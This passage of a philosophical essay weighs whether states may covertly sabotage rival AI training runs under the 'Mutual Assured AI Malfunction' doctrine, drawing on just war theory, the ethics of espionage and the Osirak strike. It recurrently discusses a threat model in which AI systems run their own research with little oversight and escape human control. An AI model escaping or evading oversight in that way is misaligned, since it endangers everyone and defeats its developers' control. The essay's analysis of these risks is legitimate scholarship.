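They do suggest one large exception. If Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons and limited force had a good chance of removing the threat, they think a state should try it even if failure would mean war. They ask what a state should do when such a threat is looming rather than imminent, but do not answer. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will want to apply this exception to AI, and the case for sabotage would then rest almost entirely on that comparison.

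Brunstetter developed the theory further in *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021). He kept the wider just cause and the escalation test, and tried to answer critics who fear that a more permissive theory makes violence too easy. In a review of the book, Christian Nikolaus Braun (not the Braun of the 2013 article) agrees that limited force can serve order, justice and peace. But he thinks it must aim at a just peace, and that leaders should also work towards a world where they need such force less often.

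His worry applies especially to AI, because a laboratory that loses a training run can start another the next week. A state determined to stop its rival from ever finishing would have to sabotage runs for years, and each operation would look small.

### Frowe's objection

The philosopher Helen Frowe argued in 2016 that a separate ethics of limited force is redundant because the traditional principles of just war already cover it, and that Brunstetter and Braun had misunderstood those principles. Brunstetter answered her in *Jus ad Vim* (2016), and Frowe wrote a short reply.

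One of her points is that escalation needs no special principle, because proportionality already requires a state to weigh all the relevant harms an act may cause, including a wider war. Someone deciding whether to break up a pub fight likewise has to consider that he might start a brawl.

The two approaches differ, though, because a high risk of war can be outweighed if it is one harm among others, but as a separate condition it rules out limited force even when a government expects that force to do more good than harm. But Brunstetter and Braun allow the benefits to outweigh the risk in the nuclear case, where the stakes are highest, so there the new condition works just like ordinary proportionality. Frowe seems to be right about this. Listing the risk separately might still help officials who would otherwise forget to consider escalation.

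Frowe also points out that causing less accidental harm does not make a weapon more discriminate. Discrimination is about whom the attacker aims at. The lack of injuries therefore shows that the spoiled run's harm is limited, but not that it passes the test of discrimination, which depends on whether the laboratory was a proper target.

Proportionality also explains Walzer's intuition that smaller force should be easier to justify. A shopkeeper who may not break a boy's arm over a chocolate bar may still grab his wrist, and we don't need a separate theory to justify that. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Brunstetter and Braun quote, had already rejected a more permissive theory. He holds that any resort to political violence, whatever its scale, must be genuinely reluctant.

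Brunstetter replies that he and Frowe have different worldviews. He says she belongs to a revisionist school that judges everyone by individual responsibility, even in war, and that this approach is too impractical to govern all international violence. He starts from how people actually judge the use of force. They apply one set of rules to law enforcement and another to war, and the rules for anything in between are unclear. He finds it deeply troubling that the American government talks about drone strikes in the language of just war.

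Frowe answers that all her objections hold on the traditional view as well as the revisionist one. She also accuses Brunstetter of confusing law with morality. The law may neglect the grey area between policing and war, but moral principles apply there as they do elsewhere.

Frowe has the stronger argument about principles. Brunstetter's concern about how governments behave is still reasonable, because officials with only two sets of rules may choose the looser one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI sabotage largely in terms borrowed from nuclear strategy, and an official who thinks in those terms could easily come to see a sabotaged training run as a very small act of war.

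On Frowe's approach, the official should ask the same questions about the spoiled run as about any other defensive harm: whether the rival is going to do something seriously wrong, whether ruining this run would help prevent it, whether something milder would work, and whether the good outweighs the harm, including the risk of war. The operation gets no special permission for being limited or secret, although a small harm is easier to outweigh than a large one.

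### Individual rights in war and peace

The revisionists, whom Frowe prefers to call reductive individualists, think that people have the same basic rights in war as in peace, including the right not to be harmed, which they normally lose only through their own conduct. Someone responsible for a wrongful threat becomes liable to harm, meaning that others do not wrong him by doing what is necessary and proportionate to stop the threat. A person does not become liable by wearing a uniform, much less by living in a rival country.

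According to the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, a harmful act must always be necessary, effective and proportionate. It must also meet one of three conditions. The first is that the person harmed is contributing without justification to a violation of someone's fundamental rights. The second is that the person is failing without justification to protect someone from such a violation. The third is that the harm brings about a morally weighty end or is a side effect of justifiably pursuing one, which permits some harm to innocent people.

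In the case of the spoiled run, this approach focuses on the people in the laboratory rather than the rival state. The owners lose money and the engineers lose months of work. A director who has promised the model to the army for an unjust invasion may well be liable to such losses, but an engineer who thinks she is building a tool for chemists probably isn't.

Preventing a disaster can justify a small harm to innocent people. If a child is drowning, a bystander may take a stranger's boat without asking, even though the owner has done nothing wrong. Most people would say that the rescuer should pay for any damage. A state that ruins an innocent engineer's work to prevent a catastrophe seems to owe her something too. But it can't compensate her without admitting what it did, so a covert saboteur normally won't.

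The main advantage of this view is that a government cannot gain permission to harm people by declaring that it is in a race or a new cold war, because the engineers' rights do not depend on what politicians call the rivalry.

Brunstetter's complaint that the view is impractical has some force here, because no intelligence service could work out how responsible each of several hundred employees is. But the complaint is weaker for a spoiled training run than for a drone strike, because an engineer wrongly targeted loses months of work rather than her life. Fabre also distinguishes acts justified by the facts from acts justified by the evidence. An official with good evidence of a coming rights violation may act on it, even if the evidence turns out to be misleading.

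### Fabre on espionage

Intelligence agencies do things in peacetime that would be wrong for private citizens, so the ethics of spying is a natural place to look for guidance. Fabre defends spying in *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022) but sets sabotage aside, noting that David Perry's *Partly Cloudy* discusses it. Her principles still carry over to sabotage fairly well, because she treats necessity, proportionality, effectiveness and discrimination as norms for causing harm in general. She finds the just war framework less useful for espionage, partly because states also spy on each other in peacetime.

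Fabre argues that a government may spy, and sometimes must, but only to thwart violations of fundamental rights. By these she means rights to the freedoms and resources people need for a flourishing life. She would allow deception, treason and hacking for that purpose. She would not allow spying to support an unjust war or purely to pursue economic interests, although economic espionage may be justified if it protects collective security or democracy.

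A state that sabotaged the training run to protect its own companies' market share would therefore act wrongly. If it did so to stop the rival from using the model to hunt down dissidents, it might be justified. A state's motives would probably be mixed, and a government that wanted to protect its companies would be tempted to claim it was acting for national security.

Applying the ethics of spying to sabotage requires some care, because spies do not usually damage what they observe. Fabre discusses two British deceptions in the Second World War that did lead to harm. To hide that they had cracked Germany's Enigma code, the British let the German navy sink some Allied ships. In Operation Crossbow, they fed Germany false reports about where its rockets were landing, which led the Germans to shorten the range. This spared people in central London but killed others in south London.

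Fabre thinks Crossbow needed more justification than the Enigma plan, because in Crossbow the British contributed to killing people, whereas in the Enigma case they let people die. The philosopher Lars Christie thinks the reverse, arguing that the Enigma plan made use of the doomed sailors. Fabre replies that the plan depended on the Germans believing their code was safe, but did not require anyone to drown.

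If she is right, a spy who puts a fault in a rival laboratory's training software needs a much stronger moral justification than a spy there who notices the same fault and keeps quiet, even though the laboratory ends up with the same useless model either way.

Fabre is unusual in thinking that an act can be fundamentally justified without proper authority. In November 1939, a German scientist named Hans Ferdinand Mayer gave the British embassy in Oslo detailed information about Germany's military electronics. Nobody had authorised him, but she thinks he was plausibly justified. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, accepts the principle but insists that in practice agencies need recorded authority, so that parliaments can hold them to account. Fabre agrees that states have a moral duty to regulate their agencies in this way where they can. An engineer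 who wrecked her own employer's model to prevent an atrocity might be justified as Mayer was, but an intelligence officer who sabotaged a foreign model without his minister's knowledge would find it much harder to justify his act.

Gartin (2023), reviewing Fabre's *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* in a CIA journal, quotes the principle that "We cannot claim a fundamental right that we deny to others." So if the United States may sabotage a Chinese training run, China may, morally as well as legally, sabotage an American one when its evidence of a threat is as good. Fabre adds that people have a duty to protect everyone, wherever they live. A state planning sabotage must therefore give weight to the rival's citizens as well as its own.

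### Is ruining data violence?

Most people would hesitate to call spoiling the training run violent, because it injures no one and doesn't smash or burn anything. If it isn't violence, a government might think it needs only a modest reason to do it.

Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, argued that traditional just war theory does not apply straightforwardly to cyberattacks. The theory's central examples are invasions and bombardments, which kill people and destroy things, while many cyberattacks do neither. Dipert thought these attacks were more like an embargo, or like jamming another country's radio from across the border. They can still do grave harm to a nation's vital interests, so he wanted theorists to consider harm more generally, including the breakdown of information systems that people depend on.

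His proposal makes some harmless-looking attacks harder to justify. It makes others easier to justify, because an attacker can sometimes make a cyberweapon's damage reversible and hand over the remedy once the other side ends its provocation. Dipert thought that if a preventive attack was ever justified, it would probably be something like a cyberattack. The damage from the spoiled run is only partly reversible, because the laboratory can delete the bad model and start again but cannot recover three months of computing.

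Cook replied to Dipert that just war theory still works perfectly well. Dipert had said that much of the American economy and defence was vulnerable to cyberattack, and Cook saw no reason why the theory could not assess a military cyberattack that did that kind of damage. The two disagree less than it seems, since both would judge an attack by the harm it does.

A more recent theory, the double-intent account, keeps the idea of violence but redefines it. It counts an act as violent if the attacker means to inflict destructive harm and chooses a method meant to stop the victim from escaping or resisting. Poisoning a friend's tea qualifies, even though it takes no force. Smashing someone's car out of spite also qualifies, but stealing it normally doesn't, because the thief gains roughly what the owner loses. The Stuxnet worm fits the definition because it damaged Iranian centrifuges and hid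 from the safety systems that might have caught it.

On this account, violence can include non-physical harm, such as secretly corrupting data so that nobody can use it. Copying secrets doesn't count as violence, and neither, usually, does flooding a website with requests so that customers can't reach it, unless this causes further damage.

The spoiled training run therefore counts as violence. The saboteur ruins something valuable and hides the tampering so that the engineers can't fix it. The laboratory has already used computing time, electricity and labour on the run, and the sabotage makes them worthless. So although the good model never existed, the saboteur does more than withhold a benefit, which is all a state does when it refuses to sell chips.

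The double-intent account is convincing about the method, and it explains why secret sabotage seems more sinister than an export ban that causes the same delay. But knowing that an act is violent is not enough to judge how strong its justification must be, since deleting a stranger's holiday photographs and deleting a hospital's records could both count as violence. Dipert's approach is more useful here because it is based on what the victims lose. Killing one guard to reach the machines would need far more justification than ruining the run, even if the run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

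Physical damage is a poor measure of that loss. In *Boston Review*, Lisa Lucile Owens imagines the United States responding to serious cyberthreats by erasing everything people in a foreign territory have created and hosted online. Under a rule that counted only tangible property, this might not count as damage at all, although a whole population would have lost its records and means of communication.

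Calling sabotage violent also affects what the victim may think it can do in return. People usually regard violence as the best justification for violence, so a government that describes a spoiled training run as a violent attack makes a forceful reply look more acceptable. It should be careful about calling its rivals' sabotage violent, particularly if it does the same things itself.

The philosopher Strawser and the computer scientist Dorothy Denning go further and argue that a state must choose cyberweapons over physical ones if its purpose is already just and it loses no significant capability. They reason that this reduces the risk to its own forces and the harm to everyone else. This is sensible advice for choosing between a cyberattack and a missile, but it doesn't help a state decide whether to attack at all.

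Having a weapon that seems so easy to justify is also dangerous. Fidler (2016), in *Just & Unjust War, Uses of Force & Coercion*, warns that cyber technologies create political and ethical incentives to use them, both in and outside war. Brunstetter and Braun raise a similar concern about drones, whose precision may tempt governments to use force more often than they need to. An agency that assumes nobody will get hurt could approve many operations that it would once have rejected.

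### What the four approaches share

On all four approaches, the state that spoils the training run must be trying to prevent a serious wrong, not just to stay ahead. The operation must have a reasonable chance of working, and it must be the case that no milder method would be enough. The harm must be proportionate and aimed only at targets the state may rightly harm. Because nobody was injured, the operation is more likely to be proportionate, but it must still meet the other conditions.

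Brunstetter and Braun's account of jus ad vim and Fabre's individualist view differ most over timing and authority. Brunstetter and Braun require an imminent threat and, in most cases, a Security Council vote. Fabre lets a state act on good evidence before the rival has done anything wrong, and does not think authority is fundamental. The two views also differ over bystanders. Jus ad vim protects them more strictly than the traditional ethics of war does, while the individualist view allows some harm to innocent people if the goal is important enough.

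Walzer wanted jus ad vim, the rules for using force short of war, to be more permissive than the rules for war. But for covert sabotage of AI, it is the most restrictive of the four frameworks, unless the exception for nuclear weapons also covers AI training runs.

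## Can a rival's AI project be a just cause for sabotage?

All four approaches allow a state to sabotage a rival's training run only to prevent a serious wrong. Writers on war use the term "just cause" for a wrong serious enough to justify force, and their standard example is an invasion. Training a model is not an invasion, so anyone who wants to justify sabotage has to show that the project itself threatens others in a way they may resist.

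Supporters of MAIM think a rival's AI project can be a just cause for sabotage because it poses two dangers, domination and loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues made the original case, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended it against critics six months later.

### Two arguments from self-defence

Neither essay numbers its steps, and both leave some of the moral premises unstated. The argument about domination goes roughly as follows:

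1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could soon build weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces.
2. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to leave them alone.
3. The likeliest route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and a small lead quickly becomes an enormous one.
4. A state that pursues this power therefore threatens its rivals' survival before it has attacked anyone.
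5. A state may defend its survival by necessary and proportionate means.
6. Sabotaging the project can be such a means.

The argument about loss of control is shorter:

1. During a recursion, AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight.
2. Nobody might be able to control the result, which would then endanger every country, including the developer's own.
3. A state may stop others from exposing its people to such a danger, even if they mean no harm.
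4. Sabotaging the project can be a necessary and proportionate way to do so.

Fear of domination and fear of losing control of AI justify different actions. A state that fears domination objects to its rival being the only owner of superintelligence, so stealing the model's weights might be enough, since the state would then have an equally good system. If the state fears loss of control, theft makes matters worse, because two laboratories would then be running the dangerous system. The two fears also give different states grounds to object. Britain has less reason than Russia to fear American domination, but Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would justifiably alarm even allies.

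Hendrycks and colleagues say that a rival's project threatens survival whether the rival keeps control of it or loses it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that nobody can dominate the world with a system that nobody controls, so whatever makes a project more likely to escape also makes it less likely to give its owner lasting power. A government may add the two risks together, but it can't claim that both are almost certain.

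### Would superintelligence bring domination?

The first argument depends on a sudden and very large advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, doubts that anyone will get one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields moving much faster than others. Scientific discoveries would still need checking and factories would still need time to make things, so rivals would have years to respond.

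Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leader's rivals can copy its methods, train their own models on its model's answers, or steal the weights. They accept that AI-driven improvements in training methods might still open up a large lead. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, experts also disagree about whether human-level AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands.

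Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if AI systems take over AI research, a lead of months could become unbeatable. They note that most leading AI companies are planning for such a handover, and say that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

That is a good reason to prepare, but harming someone to avert a danger requires more evidence than preparing for it. A woman who worries that her neighbour's barbecue might start a fire can buy an extinguisher, but she can't smash the barbecue just because nobody can rule out a fire. Premise 1 describes a real possibility, and the stakes are high enough that governments should take even a modest chance of it seriously. How likely the danger must be to justify harming other people depends partly on how soon it would arrive.

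### Imminence

In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later replied with a formula that lawyers still use: the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" (quoted in E-International Relations).

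An attack on a state that meets this test is pre-emptive. A preventive attack comes earlier, when the threat is still developing. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, defines preventive self-defence as force used to stop a serious future threat when it is unclear where or when an attack may come.

By that definition MAIM is preventive, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the word themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja sometimes prefer "preemption", and say that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an "imminent threat". But they answer another critic's objection, that a recursion might be over before anyone could react, by saying that most projections have it taking months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. That much time would also allow rivals to deliberate and choose other means.

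As of October 2026, no developer claims to have handed its research over to AI entirely. AI systems do a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, but people still direct it, and Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish AI-assisted research from a recursion. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Sabotage today would therefore be premature even by MAIM's standard, though that could change quickly once a laboratory removed people from the process.

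Supporters can answer that Webster's test is too strict for this kind of threat. By the time a superintelligent system is ready to attack, the victim may have lost any chance of stopping it. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill him on Friday, and the prisoner's only chance to overpower the kidnapper is on Monday. Hardly anyone would tell the prisoner to wait until Friday. The imminent loss of his last chance to save himself seems to be enough to justify using force on Monday.

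But the kidnapper has told the prisoner what he intends, whereas a government usually knows much less about what a rival intends to do with its data centre. The government may also be wrong to think this is its last chance to act, since it could often sabotage a later training run instead.

### Walzer's three conditions

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, offers a looser test that fits the kidnapping case better. He thinks a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", even if no attack is imminent. Such a threat requires a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

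Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Over the previous three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't mean to start the war. He still judges the Israeli strike legitimate, because Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long and accepting the new situation would have left it open to attack at any time.

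The condition about waiting is the easiest for a superintelligence project to meet, because delay would be very dangerous if recursive self-improvement could produce an unbeatable lead within months.

Preparation is harder to establish. Walzer says that the military build-up in an ordinary arms race counts as a threat only if it breaks a limit the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. States have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states discuss red lines with each other, and though they defend this mostly on strategic grounds, it also matters morally. If the United States and China agreed not to let AI systems run AI research alone, and a laboratory in one country then did so, the other country would have a much stronger complaint than it has now. A red line announced by only one government would not strengthen its complaint in the same way.

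Intent is the hardest element to establish. Most laboratories say they are building AI to cure diseases and sell software, and a government that wants the strongest AI may only be afraid of coming second. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival would reveal its belligerence if it hardened its project against sabotage and refused inspection and negotiation. Refusal is some evidence of belligerence, but hardening is very weak evidence, because any sensible owner would protect an expensive facility against threatened sabotage. Mazarr recommends that the United States harden and disperse its own AI facilities to make conflict less likely.

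Walzer's conditions fit the fear of domination but not loss of control, because a laboratory that loses control of its model never intended to hurt anyone and may be the first victim. *Preventive War* (Luban 2004) similarly does not extend a right of preventive war to threats whose gravity has nothing to do with the target's deliberate actions, because that would justify too many wars. Supporters of sabotage could reply that starting a reckless project is deliberate even if the disaster is not.

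Recklessness seems a better basis for the second argument than aggression. If a man is burning rubbish next to a dry forest and won't put out the fire, the people living nearby may put it out even though he means them no harm, but they may not slash his tyres. By the same reasoning, a state that fears loss of control may at most stop the unsupervised research. It has no justification for holding back the rival's safer AI work or putting its own companies ahead.

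All these tests were meant for war, and ruining a training run does far less harm than a war. Walzer says that measures short of war are preferable whenever they promise similar results. It is reasonable to demand less evidence for a smaller harm, but a government still needs some evidence that its rival is doing something it has no right to do. Without that evidence, the government has not shown that it has a just cause, even though sabotage is less harmful than war.

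### The case for a general ban on preventive force

Even if preventive sabotage would be right in one case, a rule that permits it may do more harm than good. Luban judges rules on preventive war by what would happen if states generally accepted them. He concludes that a general permission would make wars too frequent, but he defends a limited permission for preventive war against rogue states that pose serious threats.

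Luban also mentions a worry that goes back to the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, which Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks is more serious than Luban allows. If everyone may strike first in self-defence, I may have to shoot you in self-defence to stop you from shooting me in self-defence. When states generally accept that nobody may strike first, each can wait more safely, and knowing that the other can wait too makes waiting safer still. Without that shared rule, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first out of fear.

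Shue makes an exception for what he calls predatory terrorists, who would attack whatever anyone else did, so a rule of restraint protects nobody from them. The United States and China, by contrast, each adjust their behaviour to the other's. MAIM can work only if they do, because threats cannot deter a state that ignores them, but this responsiveness also makes Schelling's worry apply to MAIM.

Luban's exception for rogue states doesn't help much either. To invoke it, the United States and China would each have to treat the other as a rogue state, and politicians in both countries would find that easy.

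Dipert is more sympathetic to prevention. In a separate article, he argues that some preventive wars would be moral, and that most intuitions against them come from doubts about the evidence. If a government knew for certain that its neighbour would massacre its people in two years, making it wait would seem perverse. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but it makes the case for prevention depend on evidence that is especially hard to get about AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find a rival's progress harder to observe than MAIM's supporters acknowledge.

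Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane tried to address the problem of bad evidence by holding states accountable for it. Under the scheme in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), a state that wanted to use preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. Afterwards, an impartial body would check whether the state's claims had been accurate and its action proportionate. States that had lied or made mistakes would face sanctions, and so could states that had wrongly opposed action. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

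The veto is as much of an obstacle here as it was for Brunstetter and Braun, and China would hardly accept a ruling from a coalition of democracies. The later review would also be difficult, because nobody can inspect a model that was never built. An investigator could still check what the government had known, whom it had consulted and whether it had exaggerated. Buchanan and Keohane are right that a state that wants to harm others to prevent a future danger should not be the only judge of its evidence. Neither MAIM essay requires an outside judge, although both propose inspections that could provide one with evidence.

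### Osirak

The best-known precedent for destroying a dangerous technology before anyone can use it is Israel's attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it had begun operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The attack was an open use of force, far more serious than spoiling a training run, but the Israeli government's reasoning closely resembles the argument for MAIM. The government said that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons and use them against Israel, and that this was the last safe moment to act because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

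Sabotage had come first, in April 1979, when an explosion at a French port damaged parts of the reactor that were waiting for shipment to Iraq. Many people suspect Israel, which has never admitted responsibility. The French repaired the damage and the project went on.

Twelve days after the air strike, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Even the United States voted in favour. The Council affirmed Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear technology, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and nobody had proved that it had broken the treaty's limits. A Council vote doesn't settle whether the strike was right, and governments had political reasons to criticise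 Israel. Still, every Council member rejected the claim that a feared weapons programme justified a first strike.

People still argue about what the attack achieved. Its defenders point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the strike and started a secret one because of it. It had to take a slower technical route, but within a decade it had brought Iraq close to being able to build a bomb.

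Both sides may be right, because the strike could have removed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another. The effect of a similar trade-off in AI would depend on which danger the saboteur wanted to prevent. Delay has some value in preventing domination by a rival if the saboteur uses the time to catch up or negotiate. But driving a project underground could be disastrous if the danger is losing control of AI, since a secret laboratory hurrying to make up for lost time will probably supervise its models less carefully.

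Hendrycks and Khoja instead compare MAIM to later American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison has the same limitation, because Iran has also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while a rival that trains a powerful model breaks no similar promise. But a government that fears a rival's AI project has no international inspectors to reassure it, which is a good argument for establishing inspections.

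### "Unilateral and coercive"

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive". One state decides on its own what another may build and threatens to sabotage the project if the other disagrees.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while the state threatening sabotage is trying to preserve a balance. They add that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

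Coercion isn't always wrong. A homeowner who threatens to call the police on a burglar is coercing him, and no one objects. But the homeowner can see the burglar. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the state that threatens sabotage also decides whether its rival is bidding for total power, using intelligence it will not want to show anyone. Sabotage would be defensive if the rival really were making such a bid, but the burglar analogy doesn't establish that it is.

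The reply also does not cover loss of control. A laboratory that is merely careless has not tried to gain power, so a state that stops it is not restoring a balance. The state would have to say plainly that it is forcing a foreign laboratory to be more careful.

Calling the pursuit of dominance an act of war is also risky, because a government that believes it is already under attack has less reason to keep its response short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger. They may be right, but a prediction that people will come to accept a view is not a reason to think the view is correct.

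The defence is even weaker for a state that sabotages its rivals while building superintelligence itself, as Harris and Harris propose for the United States. By Hendrycks and Khoja's own standard, such a state would itself be bidding for dominance, partly through sabotage.

### Would the saboteur accept the same argument?

An official in Beijing could apply the argument about domination to American laboratories and find plenty of evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that a temporary lead in AI "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI speculating about doing ten years of research in a month. If these statements show that a recursion threatens other states, China has at least as good a case against American laboratories as the United States has against Chinese ones.

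Given premise 2, an American can't reply that a democracy would use superintelligence responsibly, though that could be true and would matter morally. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intentions. If those assurances are worthless to Russia, the United States can't demand that others accept them.

Supporters of MAIM largely accept this. The word "mutual" is in the name, and they advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their TIME essay for a wider audience, says that rivals would not stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and urges the United States to warn those rivals about their own destabilising projects. The position is consistent, provided that the United States would also treat a warning from China as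 legitimate.

It is hard to imagine an American government doing so. If Chinese hackers wrecked a training run at OpenAI, the president would not accept preserving the balance of power as a justification. A government that would be outraged to suffer such an attack should suspect its own reasons for carrying one out. Being willing to accept the rule also doesn't make it a good one. Two duellists may each accept the other's right to shoot and still face Schelling's problem.

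Before a government sabotages a rival's project to prevent a loss of control, it should stop its own companies from handing research over to AI systems with little supervision. If it allows this at home, reciprocity means it cannot complain when a rival does the same. Its own laboratories endanger its people just as much, and it can stop them with a law.

### Which projects, and what a state must try first

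Fabre holds that commercial rivalry is not a just cause for spying, and it is not a just cause for sabotage either. Luban likewise denies that threats to the economic interest in a rising standard of living are a just cause. Better evidence of a commercial threat would not justify sabotage, because losing customers to a superior product wrongs nobody. If the rival has stolen the technology, the state can respond with lawsuits, sanctions and trade restrictions.

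Most military AI gives no just cause for sabotage either. Rivals improve their weapons all the time, and Walzer does not treat this as a sufficient threat. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, even pre-emption requires clear intelligence that a rival has both the capability and the intention to do harm in the near future. A general programme to modernise the rival's army could not meet that standard, but a system it is training to choose targets for an invasion could, if its troops are gathering at the border.

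A rival's bid for superintelligence might be a just cause for sabotage because the rival could use the system to dominate others or because it could lose control of it. A state should say which danger it has in mind, because the two call for different evidence and different diplomacy. To show a threat of domination, it would need evidence not only about the model but also about how far ahead the rival is and what its leaders intend to do with that lead. To show a danger of losing control, it would need to learn how the laboratory supervises its systems. The two dangers can occur separately, because a laboratory can be careful or reckless whether it is far ahead of its competitors or well behind them.

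Last resort requires a state to try whatever has a reasonable chance of working in the time available, but not to try every alternative until it fails. Walzer says that nobody can fix in advance which measures a state must try or for how long, and he thought more diplomacy in 1967 would only have isolated Israel further. There is now time to try many such measures, as the table shows.

| Possible cause | What the state would have to show | What it should try first | Could it justify sabotage? |
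|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry | Nothing would be enough | Competition, lawsuits, open trade restrictions | No |
| Military AI | The rival plans a particular unjust attack, and this system would make a real difference to it | Warnings, talks, stronger defences, open restrictions | Sometimes, when the attack is close |
| Superintelligence: domination | The project could produce a lead nobody can close, and its owner means to use it against others | Mutual inspection, agreed limits, open restrictions, more resilient defences | Possibly, but no public evidence supports it today |
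| Superintelligence: loss of control | AI systems are running the research with too little supervision, and the result could escape | Sharing the evidence, stopping similar work at home, mutual inspection, technical help | Possibly, but only to stop the unsupervised work |

Inspection would help with both threats, because a worried state could use it to find out whether it has anything to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja support inspection but doubt that states will agree to it without strong pressure, which they expect the threat of sabotage to supply. They may be right that nervous governments negotiate more seriously. But the threat would then come before the negotiations it was supposed to follow, and a state that has not yet asked for inspection cannot claim that its rival refused.

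Other steps need no agreement. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to invest in defences that would let each survive the other's progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, likewise want to discourage conflict by making the country's AI industry more resilient. Resilience could greatly reduce the fear of domination, because a state that can survive an attack and retaliate is harder to dominate. It offers less protection from a superintelligent system that has escaped, but cooperation has better prospects in that case because the rival's leaders would be among the victims and so have their own reason to listen to a warning.

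Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider international cooperation essential and think deterrence deserves further study. They would take deterrence more seriously if substantial evidence showed that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was imminent and states still had little ability to limit the danger. Putting cooperation first is sensible, and their position leaves room for emergencies. It also means that a government planning secret sabotage must first have told its rival what it fears and what would reassure it, though it need not reveal the plan itself. A government that has kept quiet about its fears to protect the operation has not tried the most obvious alternative to sabotage.

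## Which people, systems and facilities may be targeted?

Even with a just cause and no milder option left, a government must choose what to damage, and nearly everything it could damage belongs to civilians. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, often on machines they rent from other companies. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Amazon shares a Pentagon contract for cloud computing (computing that customers rent over a network), is the main cloud provider for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and runs the servers behind banking and food-delivery apps in the Gulf. A single data centre could be used to train a new model, answer consumers' questions and process government files on the same day.

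### Who is liable, and who is a bystander

A data centre has no rights, so whether a saboteur may damage it depends on whether the people who own it, work in it or rely on it are liable to harm. They are liable if they share responsibility for a wrongful threat. In *The Morality and Law of War*, Seth Lazar explains that, for Walzer's critics, posing the threat in person is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. A politician who sends soldiers to fight an unjust war may be liable without ever touching a gun, while a child soldier who has been drugged and forced at gunpoint to shoot at people may not be.

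A justified act may still harm innocent people as a side effect. A saboteur therefore needs to know who would be harmed and whether they have done anything to deserve it. He must also be honest about whether he intends to harm innocent people or only foresees that he will.

### Five kinds of target

Sabotage is easiest to justify when the target is a cluster of processors used only to train the feared model. If the developer's leaders are knowingly letting AI systems do research without supervision, or are building the model for an unjust attack, they have little ground to complain about losing the training run. But they are liable only to the harm necessary to stop the threat. If interrupting the run is enough, the saboteur is not permitted to burn down the building. Some engineers and shareholders will have done nothing wrong, so part of the loss falls on innocent people even in this case.

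A developer can also train a model on a dedicated cluster one month and rent out the processors the next. It may use some of them to test whether its models are safe, and a saboteur who fears humans losing control of AI would be foolish to destroy that work.

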